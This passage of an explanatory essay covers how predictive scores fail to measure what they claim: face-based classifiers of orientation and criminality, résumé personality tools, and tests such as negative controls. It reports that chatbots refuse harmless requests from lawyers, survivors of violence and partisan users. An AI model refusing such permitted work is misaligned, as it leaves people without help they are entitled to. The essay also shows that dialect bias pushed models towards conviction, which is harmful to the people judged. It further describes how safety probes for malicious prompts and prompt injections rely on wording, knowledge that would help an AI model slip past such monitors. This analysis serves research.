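The third row is the most informative. Leuner reduced each face to a five-by-five grid of coloured squares, too coarse to show eyes, nose or jaw. A model trained on these grids did as well as the model that used facial shape, and achieved about 72% of the deep network's advantage over chance for men and 81% for women. The deep network may not have relied on colour, since two models can reach similar scores using different information. But a model can predict sexual orientation in these data without the shape of a face. Make-up, lighting, skin tone or the way a website compresses pictures could all make the colours differ between the groups.

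The last of these possibilities is serious, because all of the straight people's photographs came from one mixed dating site, while about 90% of the photographs Leuner downloaded of gay men and 93% of those of gay women came from sites for gay men or gay women only. Leuner randomly chose which downloads to check, so the final set probably has a similar mix. The replication therefore has nearly the same fault that Bowyer and colleagues found in the work on criminality.

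Leuner confirmed that models can predict sexual orientation from dating photographs, but did not reproduce the pattern that the hormone theory was meant to explain. Wang and Kosinski's models were more accurate for men, while Leuner's were more accurate for women. The outline of the face was among the best predictors in the original study but among the worst in the replication. Differences between the two samples might account for some of this, but the evidence linking jaw shape to orientation is now much weaker.

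Tests of the grooming explanation also had mixed results. When Leuner balanced the groups so that equal shares of gay and straight men had facial hair, the score hardly changed, so facial hair was not responsible for it. Balancing glasses made no difference either, but gay and straight men in these data already wore glasses equally often, so the test could not have shown much. Too few straight women wore glasses to run that test on women, and nobody tested make-up. Head angle was only weakly related to orientation, though Leuner had already removed photographs with steep angles. Leuner also tried the models on three people who had each posed twice, once to look stereotypically straight and once to look stereotypically gay. Every model gave the same answer for both pictures of a person. This is evidence against the models relying only on glasses and camera angle, but it is weak because there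 were only six photographs, with similar lighting and clothes.

Kosinski defends the research as a warning. He argues that companies and governments already have the photographs and the software, and that gay people and policymakers need to know the risk. This defence could hold even if the hormone theory is wrong, because police in a country that punishes homosexuality could do great harm with a model that relied entirely on grooming. But the model would have to work outside dating sites. People choose dating-site pictures to attract a particular kind of partner, which they don't do with passport photographs. If the model's score comes partly from differences between websites, the risk of exposure from other photographs is smaller than the published figures suggest.

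A model that works badly poses a different danger because it misidentifies people. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 men are gay, and that police use a threshold that catches 73% of gay men and wrongly flags 27% of straight men. A score of .81 allows roughly those rates. The police would flag about 37 gay men and 257 straight men. Todorov worries that even discussing such tools may encourage repressive governments to try them, and a government that believed the headline figure could persecute all 294 men.

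### Impressions and traits

People tend to agree in their impressions of faces, so a model can learn to predict how most people will judge a face. Researchers can check its predictions against the judgments of new raters. If the model predicts that people will find a man trustworthy and they do, it is right about the impression even if he is dishonest. To check whether the model detects trustworthiness itself, researchers would need evidence of how the people in the photographs behave, which more raters can't provide.

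Safra and colleagues (2020) trained an algorithm on raters' judgements of how trustworthy computer-generated faces looked, then applied it to European portraits painted between 1500 and 2000. The scores rose over time. They called this rise "suggestive of an actual shift in social trust" and linked it to falling violence and the spread of democratic values.

Spanton and Guest (2022), in *Measuring Trustworthiness or Automating Physiognomy?*, object that this infers how people behave from how they look. Someone can smile while uncomfortable or in order to deceive. They add that the algorithm measured even impressions poorly, since its scores for real faces correlated only .22 with human ratings, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Suppose impressions correlated .20 with people's conduct, and the scores were related to conduct only through impressions. The correlation between scores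 and conduct would then be .22 × .20, or about .04.

The historical conclusion needs further assumptions. The raters were mostly modern Westerners, who may not judge a face as people did in 1600, and the sitters were mostly wealthy white men. A change in how painters flattered their clients could also have raised the scores. According to Spanton and Guest, the link between the scores and democratic values was not significant in one set of portraits, and in the other it disappeared once the analysis allowed for the passage of time. Safra and colleagues later added a note to their online materials saying that the algorithm rates only perceived trustworthiness. The note reasonably describes what they trained the algorithm to do, but it leaves their claim about society without support.

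Wu and Zhang retreated in a similar way. In their reply, they said their only motive was to find out whether machines can acquire human-like perceptions of faces. But they had trained their classifiers on police records, not on people's perceptions. The closest they came to studying impressions was asking 50 students which of seven computer-generated faces looked more criminal. Bowyer and colleagues point out that the original paper also relied on Todorov's work on first impressions to make its aim plausible, although Todorov rejects the idea that faces reveal character.

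An impression can still predict what happens to someone, because other people act on it. If employers prefer applicants who look confident, a model of how confident people look will predict salaries without detecting confidence. The same could apply to convictions if a defendant's face influences judges or juries. A classifier trained on biased verdicts can learn that bias, although Wu and Zhang presented their method as free of human bias.

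### Accuracy as evidence for a theory

*The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (Andrews, Smart and Birhane, 2024) traces these problems to a common habit of reasoning. Researchers train a model, find that it predicts a label, and treat its accuracy as evidence that the face reveals a hidden trait. But inferring a hidden trait from a pattern in pictures always requires a theory of what connects them. If researchers leave that theory unstated, nobody criticises it before a company or government acts on the results. If the theory is wrong, those actions will probably harm the people affected.

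Some of the examples Andrews and colleagues discuss are crude. One study reported 89.5% accuracy at classifying faces as normal, drug-addicted, autistic or criminal, but didn't explain who had assigned the labels. Another tested a lie detector for video interviews on four people. One product marketed to defence contractors supposedly detects "terrorism" and "bingo playing". Wang and Kosinski, by contrast, stated their theory clearly. Andrews and colleagues still fairly object that high accuracy doesn't favour their hormone theory over make-up or lighting, since any of these could produce it.

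Part of their argument goes further than the evidence. They borrow a comparison from Lichtenberg, who thought it foolish to expect to read character from faces when people could not forecast the weather two days ahead, since weather is much simpler than a human life. Complexity is a good reason to doubt that a photograph reveals someone's character in detail, but it doesn't rule out weak correlations, which researchers often find in complicated systems.

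### Personality from graduates' and celebrities' photographs

In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to score the LinkedIn photographs of 96,909 people with American business degrees on the "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They weighted the five scores by how well each predicted pay, then compared graduates in the top and bottom fifths for "desirable" personality. In their first job after the degree, men in the top fifth earned 8.4% more than men in the bottom fifth, and women in the top fifth earned 11.8% more than women in the bottom fifth. These gaps shrank to 4.3% and 4.7% after adjusting for race, age, attractiveness, business school and features of the photograph such as blurriness and smiling. In a revised version, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2026)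 add that people earn more when their traits match what their occupation requires.

A data company estimates the pay figures from facts such as job title, employer, location and seniority, so the face scores predict what kind of job someone has, not whether they earn more than a colleague in the same post. The "desirable" mix of traits also changes with the outcome. Extraversion counts in a graduate's favour for pay but against them for the ranking of their business school.

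The personality scores come from an updated version of an algorithm that Kachur, Osin and colleagues described in *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (2020). They trained the original on photographs from 12,447 volunteers who had filled in a personality questionnaire. For new faces, its scores correlated between .14 and .36 with people's own answers. Given two people, it correctly picked the one who had rated themselves higher on a trait 58% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The volunteers chose which pictures to upload, and someone who thinks of themselves as orderly may well choose a tidy, well-lit one. Kachur and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest treating such a photograph as behaviour that may contain clues besides the shape of the face.

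Guenzel and colleagues offer two kinds of evidence that the scores are sound. First, they scored a second photograph of 273 graduates, taken on average eight years earlier, and the two sets of scores agreed fairly well. This is evidence of reliability, but scores that reflected only skin colour or nose shape would also be stable over eight years. Second, some traits relate to education and work much as they do in questionnaire studies. Conscientiousness, for example, is associated with better schools. Cronbach and Meehl wanted this kind of evidence, though agreeableness predicted a better school for men and a worse one for women.

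A harder test is Campbell and Fiske's requirement that traits relate to each other in the same pattern under every method. The men's scores fail it:

| Pair of traits, men only | Questionnaires (Kachur and colleagues) | Photo scores (Guenzel and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | .41 | −.30 |
| Agreeableness and extraversion | .32 | −.40 |
| Agreeableness and openness | .20 | −.51 |
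| Conscientiousness and openness | −.12 | .64 |
| Extraversion and openness | .25 | .74 |

Agreeableness and conscientiousness were positively correlated in the men's questionnaires but are negatively correlated in their photo scores. This may be because several of the men's photo scores respond to the same few features of a picture. That explanation is more likely than a distortion caused by selection into business school, because the women were selected too, and their photo scores for the two traits correlate at .51, close to the questionnaire figure of .40. Kachur and colleagues had raised a similar possibility about their own scores, which also tended to correlate with one another more strongly than the questionnaire scores did. They suggested that differences in picture quality might be responsible.

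The photo scores may therefore predict careers without measuring personality. Employers may react to the same features as the algorithm, or family money may pay for both good dentistry and a good start in business. Guenzel and colleagues do not examine how others perceive a graduate's personality, so they can't distinguish the first explanation from their own. They say they don't recommend using the scores for hiring, partly because a person who worked hard to become more conscientious might still have the same face.

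In *Knowing You at First Glance*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe their target more carefully, as "apparent" personality, meaning the impression a face gives. Their model predicts one of the 16 Myers-Briggs types, which they want robots to use to decide how to address someone they have just met. Its first guess was right for 26.39% of 216 people, compared with 22.22% for the best of the ordinary face models they tested, a difference of nine people.

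However, their labels come from votes on a website called the Personality Database, and the photographs come largely from collections of celebrities' faces. Voters may know an actor from years of films and interviews, so the votes record a reputation rather than a first impression. The robot would also have to work out how a shy woman who resembles a famous extrovert wants to be spoken to, which depends on her and not on how she looks to others.

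### Designs that could separate faces from photographs

If a re-analysis shows that another explanation fits the data as well as the original one, the original result is no longer evidence that faces reveal the trait. The re-analysis can't show that faces contain no information about the trait, because both explanations could be true. For instance, Leuner's results with coloured squares don't rule out a small difference in facial shape that the squares can't show.

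Researchers at Cornell University found that people could tell criminals from non-criminals in photographs, but the researchers had mixed mugshots with pictures of students on campus. A later Cornell study took all its photographs from the same source, and Bowyer and colleagues report that people's accuracy was then low but still above chance. The study concluded that things other than the face probably had a large influence on decisions, and it advised against using the results in criminal justice.

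Bowyer and colleagues think the search for a criminal face is hopeless, but they suggest better experiments for anyone who disagrees. A researcher could compare pairs in which only one person has a criminal record. The pairs could be identical twins, or similar-looking people cropped from the same group photograph, such as a sports team's, so that the camera, lighting and occasion are the same. Someone else should keep the test photographs and allow only a few attempts, so that researchers cannot adjust a model until it happens to do well. If a model failed on several thousand such pairs, any signal would have to be very small, although no experiment could prove that it was zero.

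The fictitious chatbot company can make the same mistake without photographs. Suppose it takes its examples of violent users from old case files that reviewers have trimmed and annotated, and its examples of harmless users from last month's raw logs. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by date or formatting. The company should draw both groups from the same logs and months, and then test the classifier on accounts from a third source, as Bowyer and colleagues did with their 689 faces.

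## Experiments that change the input and watch the score

Even if the company draws its violent and harmless users from the same logs, it won't know which features of an account its classifier uses. It can find out more directly by changing one thing about an account and scoring it again. The score should move if the change affects the construct and stay the same if it doesn't. Leuner used a similar principle by blurring faces to remove their shape, and models could still predict the label.

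Developers need to test both changes that should affect the score and changes that shouldn't, because a bad classifier can look good on either test alone. A classifier that gives every account a score of 0.5 never reacts to spelling or dialect, so it passes every test that uses irrelevant changes. One that flags any message containing the word "kill" will often react correctly when someone deletes a threat.

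Developers also have to decide in advance which changes are irrelevant, which depends on what the score is supposed to mean. A user's age may be relevant if "violence risk" means the chance of an assault in the next year, but it is irrelevant if the term means that the user has stated an intention to hurt somebody. Without a definition, developers could call any unwelcome result a sensible reaction to the change.

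### Personality scores and file formats

The simplest experiments change something clearly irrelevant to the trait being measured. Two companies, Humantic AI and Crystal, sell software that predicts job applicants' personalities from their résumés or LinkedIn profiles. In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022) collected these documents from 94 graduate students and submitted them in several versions. They required the scores from two versions to correlate at .90 or more, a common minimum for tests used to make decisions about individuals.

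Crystal scores people on dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness. When the researchers submitted the same résumés as PDF files and as plain text, the scores correlated .82 for dominance and .83 for influence, both below the minimum, and just over .91 for steadiness and conscientiousness. Individual scores can change a lot even when the correlation is that high. Two students' steadiness scores roughly doubled, from about 30 to about 60 out of 100, when their résumés were PDFs instead of plain text, and two others' roughly halved.

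Humantic AI's scores hardly changed between PDF and Word versions of a résumé, with correlations of at least .98. When the researchers added a link to each student's LinkedIn profile, the new scores correlated only .08 to .69 with the old ones, apparently because the software read the linked profile instead of the résumé. The researchers scored the two versions about four months apart, so a software update could explain part of the difference. It probably doesn't explain most of it, because scores for unchanged résumés still correlated above .96 after a month.

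Crystal's personality scores from students' résumés correlated only .23 to .53 with its scores from the same students' LinkedIn profiles. The different wording of the two documents may explain some of the disagreement, but it is still a problem because each student has one personality, and employers can use the software to compare an applicant scored from a résumé with one scored from a profile.

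Rhea and colleagues treat stability as necessary for validity but not sufficient. They didn't check whether any student was really steady or dominant.

### Probes that learned the form of a sentence

One way to detect malicious prompts with little extra computation is to reuse calculations that a language model has already made. As the model processes a prompt, it produces long lists of numbers called hidden states, and developers can train a small classifier, called a probe, on them. Several research groups had reported that probes separate malicious prompts from harmless ones almost perfectly, which suggested that the hidden states represent harmfulness and that probes can detect it. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested that interpretation in several steps in *False Sense of Security*.

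They first repeated the earlier result. They trained each probe on one collection of malicious prompts and one of ordinary prompts, then tested it on other prompts from the same two collections. Accuracy was above 98%.

The next test used new collections of prompts. One probe had scored 99.4% on familiar data, but it detected none of the malicious prompts in one new collection and 1.2% of those in another. Across seven models, the best result on a new malicious collection was 43.4%. The probes did much better on new harmless prompts, mostly because they classified nearly all unfamiliar prompts as harmless.

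The researchers then trained a much simpler classifier that only counts words and short phrases. On familiar data it was usually more than 95% accurate, and never less than 84%. This shows that a classifier can pass the standard test without any concept of harm, but it doesn't prove that the probes were also relying on wording.

The most informative step changed the meaning of the malicious prompts but kept their form. GPT-4o replaced the harmful content with something innocent while preserving the grammar and length, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". For a probe on Gemma-3-4b, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 24.4%. Since the rewritten prompts are all harmless, this means the probe still flagged about three quarters of them as malicious.

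Finally, GPT-4o rephrased the harmless rewrites to keep their meaning but remove the typical sentence form. Most of the false alarms disappeared. The table shows results for one collection of malicious prompts.

| Model | Accuracy on original test | Harmless rewrites flagged | Rephrased harmless rewrites flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
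| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

The last two columns are the best evidence in the paper. The prompts in both are harmless and have the same meaning, so harmfulness can't explain why the probes flagged one version and passed the other. The probes had learned to detect phrasing that was common in the malicious collection and rare in the ordinary one. A dataset has the same flaw when its photographs of criminals come from the police and its photographs of everyone else come from websites.

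The probes also reacted to particular words. They raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of a set of innocent questions with alarming vocabulary, such as how to "kill" a Python process (stop a computer program).

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the language models directly whether prompts were safe, and the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of them. The researchers conclude that the models do understand harmfulness and that the probes fail to use this understanding. This result is better evidence than the probes' 98%, since nobody had trained the models on those collections for this test. But the test used the original prompts, so it can't show whether the models' answers depended on meaning or form. For that, the researchers would also have had to ask about the harmless rewrites, such as the one about bread.

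In these experiments, each probe was trained on at most 500 prompts per collection, all in English, and the language models were all open, with at most 72 billion parameters. A company's classifier may have been trained on far more varied data, so these error rates don't carry over to it. But anyone who can submit text to that classifier can run the same comparisons on it.

### Later tests with closer comparisons

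More varied training data helps. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained probes on many collections at once and tested each probe on a collection left out of its training. On the index used for the polygraph, where .5 is chance, one model's probe fell from .996 to .912, a much smaller drop than Wang and colleagues found. However, another classifier correctly identified a prompt's collection from the hidden states 96.6% of the time. Eleven of the collections were either entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a probe could label their prompts correctly by identifying the source.

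David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added an instruction to the end of each prompt asking the language model to classify the prompt, then used a probe to read the hidden states at that instruction. This improved results on unseen collections of prompts by up to about four points. Asking for the meaningless labels "A" and "B" improved the ranking of prompts about as much as asking for "malicious" and "benign", so the gain probably didn't come from the model considering harm. David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness.

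*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) uses a harder test, with pairs of requests on the same topic. One request in each pair asks for harmful help and the other for help with legitimate work, such as studying a malicious program after an attack. Probes on five models scored at least .996 on the usual broad comparison, but between .70 and .86 on the main set of 70 pairs. At thresholds chosen on the broad data, the probes caught at least 94% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate ones.

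The harmful request got the higher score in 83% to 93% of pairs, but ranking requests correctly within pairs does not ensure that a single threshold can separate harmful requests from legitimate ones. Suppose the harmful and legitimate requests score 0.9 and 0.8 in one pair, and 0.6 and 0.5 in another. Any threshold that catches both harmful requests also flags the legitimate one that scored 0.8.

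These probes flagged at most about 1% of the innocent questions that contained alarming words, compared with the 40% to 80% that Wang and colleagues reported for their own probes. So alarming words don't mislead every probe, but a probe that handles such words well can still confuse a topic with a harmful purpose.

Classifiers could learn the distinction when Schwarz trained them on the hidden states of three models using the matched pairs themselves, scoring at least .98 on held-out pairs. But a classifier that only counted words scored about .95 after the same training, so wording alone was enough to get most of the answers right, even in carefully matched pairs.

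Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, used matched cases to find and repair a fault in probes that detect prompt injections. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email. They found that seven simple numbers, which recorded how far the conversation had got and how long the texts were, were enough to score .91 to .98 on the standard test for detecting injections. They then tested ordinary probes on harmless cases. Across six models, the probes flagged a median of 80% of cases that showed the same moment in the same conversation without the injection, and 98% of innocent notices in the attacker's formatting.

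After the researchers added such cases to the training data, those figures fell to 17% and 11%. False alarms also stayed low in applications that the training data hadn't covered. In those applications, however, the retrained classifier flagged only 58% of attacks written as plain text, compared with 95% for the ordinary probe. Some of the earlier detections had evidently depended on the same cues as the false alarms, so a company that retrains its classifier this way has to check again which attacks it misses.

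### The same meaning in another dialect

Sociolinguists have long played people recordings in different dialects and asked them to judge the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted this "matched guise" method for language models in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a translation into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy", and its translation begins "I am so happy". They asked 12 models, up to GPT-4, what a person who says such things tends to be like.

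GPT-4 associated the African American English versions most strongly with the adjectives "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked about African Americans by name, its top adjectives included "intelligent" and "brilliant". A developer who tested only reactions to named groups would have missed this prejudice.

In another experiment, the models judged imaginary defendants accused of an unspecified crime, and the only evidence was a tweet. They preferred conviction in 68.7% of cases when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, the models preferred a death sentence to life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English.

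Even the 62.1% conviction rate is too high, because a tweet about waking from a nightmare is not evidence of a crime. The models had to choose between conviction and acquittal, and a sound judge would have acquitted every time. The experiment therefore also works as a negative control, which the models failed in both dialects.

The conviction and sentencing figures combine the translated pairs with a second set of unrelated tweets, which may differ in topic as well as dialect. Hofmann and colleagues report that the two sets gave consistent results. They also found that texts with more features of the dialect evoked stronger stereotypes, and they found evidence that the models weren't simply reacting badly to any non-standard writing. Together these findings make dialect the most likely cause.

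The models in that study are old, but newer research has found similar prejudice. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models on judgements relevant to housing. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than standard American English, and Nigerian Pidgin fared worst overall. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that the bias grows when a model compares two versions directly instead of rating each alone. A company that uses a model to rank accounts for review should therefore test it on ranking as well as on single accounts. Both studies concern descriptions of people, so the conviction figures still apply only to the older models.

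### What users say about themselves

A chatbot also makes a judgement when it refuses a request. Researchers can test what affects that judgement by keeping the request the same and changing what the user says about themselves. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024) introduced themselves to GPT-3.5 with short invented biographies, then made requests that it sometimes refused. It refused 76% of requests for conservative arguments when the user had claimed to be liberal and 44% when the user had claimed to be conservative. It refused 40% of requests for liberal arguments from users who had claimed to be liberal and 68% from those who had claimed to be conservative.

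Even a user's favourite American football team affected how often GPT-3.5 refused requests. It refused Los Angeles Chargers fans more often than Philadelphia Eagles fans, by 5 percentage points for dangerous or otherwise restricted information and by more for political requests. It also refused restricted information to women more often than to men, and to Asian Americans more often than to other ethnic groups.

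The results for demographic groups are less certain, because each group had only five biographies. When the researchers wrote a second set of biographies for the same ethnic group, the refusal rate for restricted information changed significantly, so part of the difference between groups could come from other details in the biographies. The political results don't have this problem, since refusals of political requests did not differ significantly between two sets for the same group.

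Newer models also react to biographies. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 17.9% of political questions that came with a biography, and GPT-6 Luna refused 2.4%. Llama 4 Scout refused more than four times as often when the biography suggested a conservative (13.5% against 3.1%). *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) found in an experiment with two open models that stating a Black identity raised refusals. According to *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025), the choice of model affects mistaken refusals more than the user's stated identity does, and newer model families mostly make fewer of them. A company therefore can't rely on tests of someone else's model or of its own previous one.

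Unlike a user's football team, a user's stated profession can be relevant to a request. A defense lawyer has ordinary reasons to ask about crimes, so saying "I'm a defense lawyer" should not make a chatbot more likely to refuse a harmless legal question. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026) found that such statements made four small open models refuse harmless requests 2 to 20 times as often. The models may have been reacting to the vocabulary of crime and courts.

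AI systems can also misread people who describe violence done to them. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), researchers asked language models to identify themes in interviews with survivors of gun violence, and the models refused 44% of the requests on average. Some refusals described the material as promoting or glorifying violence, although the researchers had explained their purpose. This wasn't a controlled experiment, but it gives anyone testing a violence-risk score a reason to include survivors of violence.

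### A test for the violence-risk score

The fictitious company can combine these methods. Suppose it has narrowed its target to stated threats. Writers produce 200 conversations in which a user angrily threatens a named colleague, and four altered versions of each. People who speak the dialect write the dialect versions. Two checkers who can't see the scores confirm that each version makes the intended change, stays about the same length, and otherwise differs little from the original. Before scoring anything, the company writes down how many wrong reactions it will accept.

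The results here are invented.

| Version | Should the system flag it? | Flagged, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Angry threat against a named colleague | Yes | 184 |
| Equally angry complaint, no threat | No | 150 |
| Same threat in calm wording | Yes | 88 |
| Same threat in another dialect | Yes | 192 |
| Same words, spoken by a character in the user's play | No | 171 |

The score depends much more on anger than on threats. Taking out the anger removes 96 flags, while taking out the threat removes only 34. If the company looked only at the first row, it would miss this dependence and report that the system catches 92% of threats.

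In the dialect test, the company should compare individual conversations as well as the totals, because dialect can affect the flags even when the totals are as close as 184 and 192. Suppose that when the dialect changed, 10 conversations gained a flag and 2 lost theirs. If dialect had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur only about 4% of the time. Those 10 would also be most of the 16 conversations that could gain a flag, since the other original threats already had one. The company should repeat the test on conversations that score close to the threshold, where a small change in score decides whether a reviewer reads somebody's messages.

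Since users can lie about writing a play, the writers should include evidence of the play in these conversations, such as several earlier scenes with the same characters. If the system still flags 171 of these conversations, it is hardly using the context.

The company should add harmless conversations that were not adapted from threatening ones, such as a nurse asking about stab wounds or a survivor describing an attack. It could then train the classifier on some of the matched versions, as Kale and Vishwanath did. The next test would need new conversations by different writers, because a classifier can learn one team's wording habits, as happened with the word counts in Schwarz's pairs.

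### If the score passes

Passing this kind of test shows only that the score holds up under the changes someone tried. In *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), replacing words with synonyms lowered the probes' results by less than one point. But in one comparison from the same audit, a classifier given only each prompt's length scored .995. The synonym test could not have revealed this problem, because swapping synonyms barely changes a prompt's length.

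The writers also can't change anybody's intentions, only what a user expresses, and the invented conversations have no real user. Schwarz makes this limit explicit by labelling the request as written and leaving hidden intent out of the target. If the company's score passed every comparison in the table, the company could say that the score detects stated threats in many styles of writing, but not that it predicts violence.

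The company also decides in advance which answers count as correct, and it may be wrong. If its staff wrongly believe that an interest in knives is a sign of danger, a classifier trained on their labels will pass a test in which they expect a knife collection to raise the score.

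## Statistical tests of whether a score predicts the wrong thing

Experiments on invented conversations show what changes a score, but not what the score predicts about real people. A company can test that with its user records if it first decides which facts about users the score should not predict.

### Negative controls

Elderly people who get a flu vaccination are less likely to go to hospital during the flu season than those who don't. Researchers found virtually the same difference in the months before the season, according to *Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness*. Hospital stays in those months served as a negative control, because the vaccine couldn't have prevented flu that hadn't arrived. The vaccinated people were probably healthier to begin with, so their lower rate of hospital stays during the season doesn't show that the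 vaccine works.

A good negative control is something the cause under study can't affect but that is open to the same biases as the outcome of interest (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, *Negative controls and how to use them*, 2026). The fictitious company could use its reviewers' verdicts on spam. Wanting to hurt someone doesn't make a person send spam, but a reviewer who dislikes a user's tone may judge that user harshly on both violence and spam. If the violence-risk score predicts whom the reviewers will call a spammer, the model has probably learned something about the reviewers. Verdicts from an automatic spam filter wouldn't work, because the filter doesn't share the reviewers' prejudices. *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes* makes the same point about medical research, where the control must depend on the same hidden factors that determine whether anyone notices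 the outcome of interest.

A score may still be biased even if a negative control shows no association. There may be too few cases to detect one, two biases may cancel out, or the control may lack the bias that matters. *Negative controls* adds that an association can also mislead if it comes from a bias that affects only the control. Researchers often don't explain why the control and the variable of interest should share a bias. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers, and only 4.3% of them did.

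Many facts about users can't serve as negative controls because they are related to violence. Young people commit more of it than old people, so even a perfect violence-risk score would predict youth to some extent. The company then has to find out whether its score predicts youth better than a perfect score would.

### Differential prediction

It can start by comparing people who have the same score. Suppose that among users who score 0.8, 4% of those over 25 later attack someone, but only 1% of those under 25 do. The score overrates the danger of young users, perhaps because the model reacts to youth itself. Psychologists call such a gap differential prediction, and since the work of Anne Cleary in 1968 they have used it as a standard definition of bias in tests. Statisticians usually look for it by fitting an equation like this one:

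log-odds of violence = a + b × score + c × group + d × score × group

The group variable is 1 for users under 25 and 0 for everyone else. If c and d are both zero, a given score means the same risk in both groups. If only c differs from zero, one group is more violent than the other at every score. If d differs from zero, the score separates violent from peaceful people better in one group.

A gap doesn't prove that the model reacts to youth, because a score that measures violence risk with some random error will also produce one if the groups really differ in violence. The absence of a gap proves even less when the outcome is a reviewer's verdict. If reviewers overestimate the risk from young users as much as the model does, the score and the verdicts will be wrong about the same users and the equation will show no gap.

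### Coston's test

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, January 2026) compares outcomes instead of groups. Developers name one or more acceptable proxies, which are recorded outcomes the score should predict, and an impermissible proxy, which it should not predict. Each proxy must be a yes-or-no outcome. The test doesn't require a record of the construct itself. Campbell and Fiske's matrix relies on similar comparisons between correlations, but it has no rule for deciding when a difference is too large to be due to chance.

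With one acceptable proxy, the test has four steps:

1. Calibrate the score separately for each outcome. Using people set aside for this purpose, the developers fit the curve P(outcome) = 1 / (1 + exp(A × score + B)), with a different A and B for each outcome. A score of 0.8 might become a 5% probability of assault and a 60% probability of being under 25.
2. Calculate each person's loss for each outcome. One option is the squared error, (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 or 0. Another is log loss, which punishes confident mistakes more heavily.
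3. Subtract each person's loss on the acceptable outcome from their loss on the impermissible one. A positive difference means that the score did better on the acceptable outcome.
4. Test the null hypothesis that the average difference is zero or less, meaning that the score predicts the impermissible outcome at least as well. The score passes if the p-value, the chance of a result this favourable under the null hypothesis, is 5% or less.

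Coston recommends the Wilcoxon signed-rank test for the last step unless the differences follow a bell curve without outliers. Suppose five people have differences of +0.30, +0.20, +0.12, +0.08 and −0.05. The developers rank the differences by size, ignoring the signs, then add the ranks of the positive differences and subtract those of the negative ones, which gives 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 − 1 = 13. If plus and minus were equally likely for each person, 2 of the 32 possible patterns of signs would give a total of at least 13. The p-value is therefore 6.25%, so the score doesn't pass, although it did better on the acceptable outcome for four of the five people.

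With several acceptable proxies, the developers rank each person's losses from lowest to highest, then average the rank of the loss for the impermissible proxy across people. If there are three acceptable proxies and the impermissible one is no different from them, its average rank should be 2.5. A computer then shuffles each person's losses among the four proxies many times and recalculates the average each time, to show how far above 2.5 it could rise by chance. The p-value is roughly the share of shuffles that give an average rank at least as high as the real one.

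A score can pass this version and still fail Coston's definition, which requires a higher loss on the impermissible outcome than on every acceptable one. If the impermissible outcome ranked third of four for everybody, its average rank would be 3 and the score would pass, even though the score predicted one acceptable outcome worse than the impermissible one.

Coston stresses that failing to pass is inconclusive. The score may predict the impermissible outcome as well as it predicts the acceptable one, or the sample may be too small to show a difference, as it was with five people. The 5% limit applies only to how often a bad score passes, so a good score can fail more often than that.

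Developers who test many impermissible outcomes, or many versions of a model, give a bad score more chances to pass by luck. Coston advises them to write down the hypotheses and their order in advance. They can test each at the 5% significance level as long as the score keeps passing, but after a failure they must apply a stricter threshold to the rest. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests. Holm's method applies the strictest threshold to the smallest p-value and relaxes it for each larger one. Coston also warns against adjusting a model until it passes, because a failure should lead developers to reconsider their choice of target.

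### Law students and defendants

Coston first tries the test on a model that an admissions office might build. It uses applicants' undergraduate grades and law school entrance exam scores to predict whether their first-year grades will be above the median. The acceptable proxies are first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The table shows how well the model predicts each outcome, measured by the index used for the polygraph (where .5 is chance) and by rank correlation.

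| Outcome | Index | Correlation with the model's score |
|---|---|---|
| First-year grades | .63 | .22 |
| Final grades | .65 | .27 |
| Passing the bar exam | .76 | .27 |
| Gender | .50 | .00 |
| Race (white or not) | .89 | .33 |

The model passed the test for gender. Of the four outcomes, it predicted gender worst for 45.7% of people and best for 2.4%. It failed the test for race, with a p-value close to 1.

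Coston then retrained the model with a method designed to keep it from using race. Its correlation with race fell to .12, below its correlations with first-year grades (.17), final grades (.22) and the bar exam (.15). The new model also failed the test for race, though the correlations alone might have suggested that the method had worked. Coston takes this as a reason to prefer the test to correlations.

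The other analysis uses COMPAS scores for defendants in Broward County, Florida. Researchers had found that simple models using only age and past offences do about as well as complicated ones, so Coston tests whether COMPAS predicts re-arrest better than it predicts being under 25. COMPAS failed this test, again with a p-value near 1. With race as the impermissible outcome, the p-value was .0255, just above the limit of .025 that applied because of the earlier failure. An appendix, however, lists this p-value as about zero.

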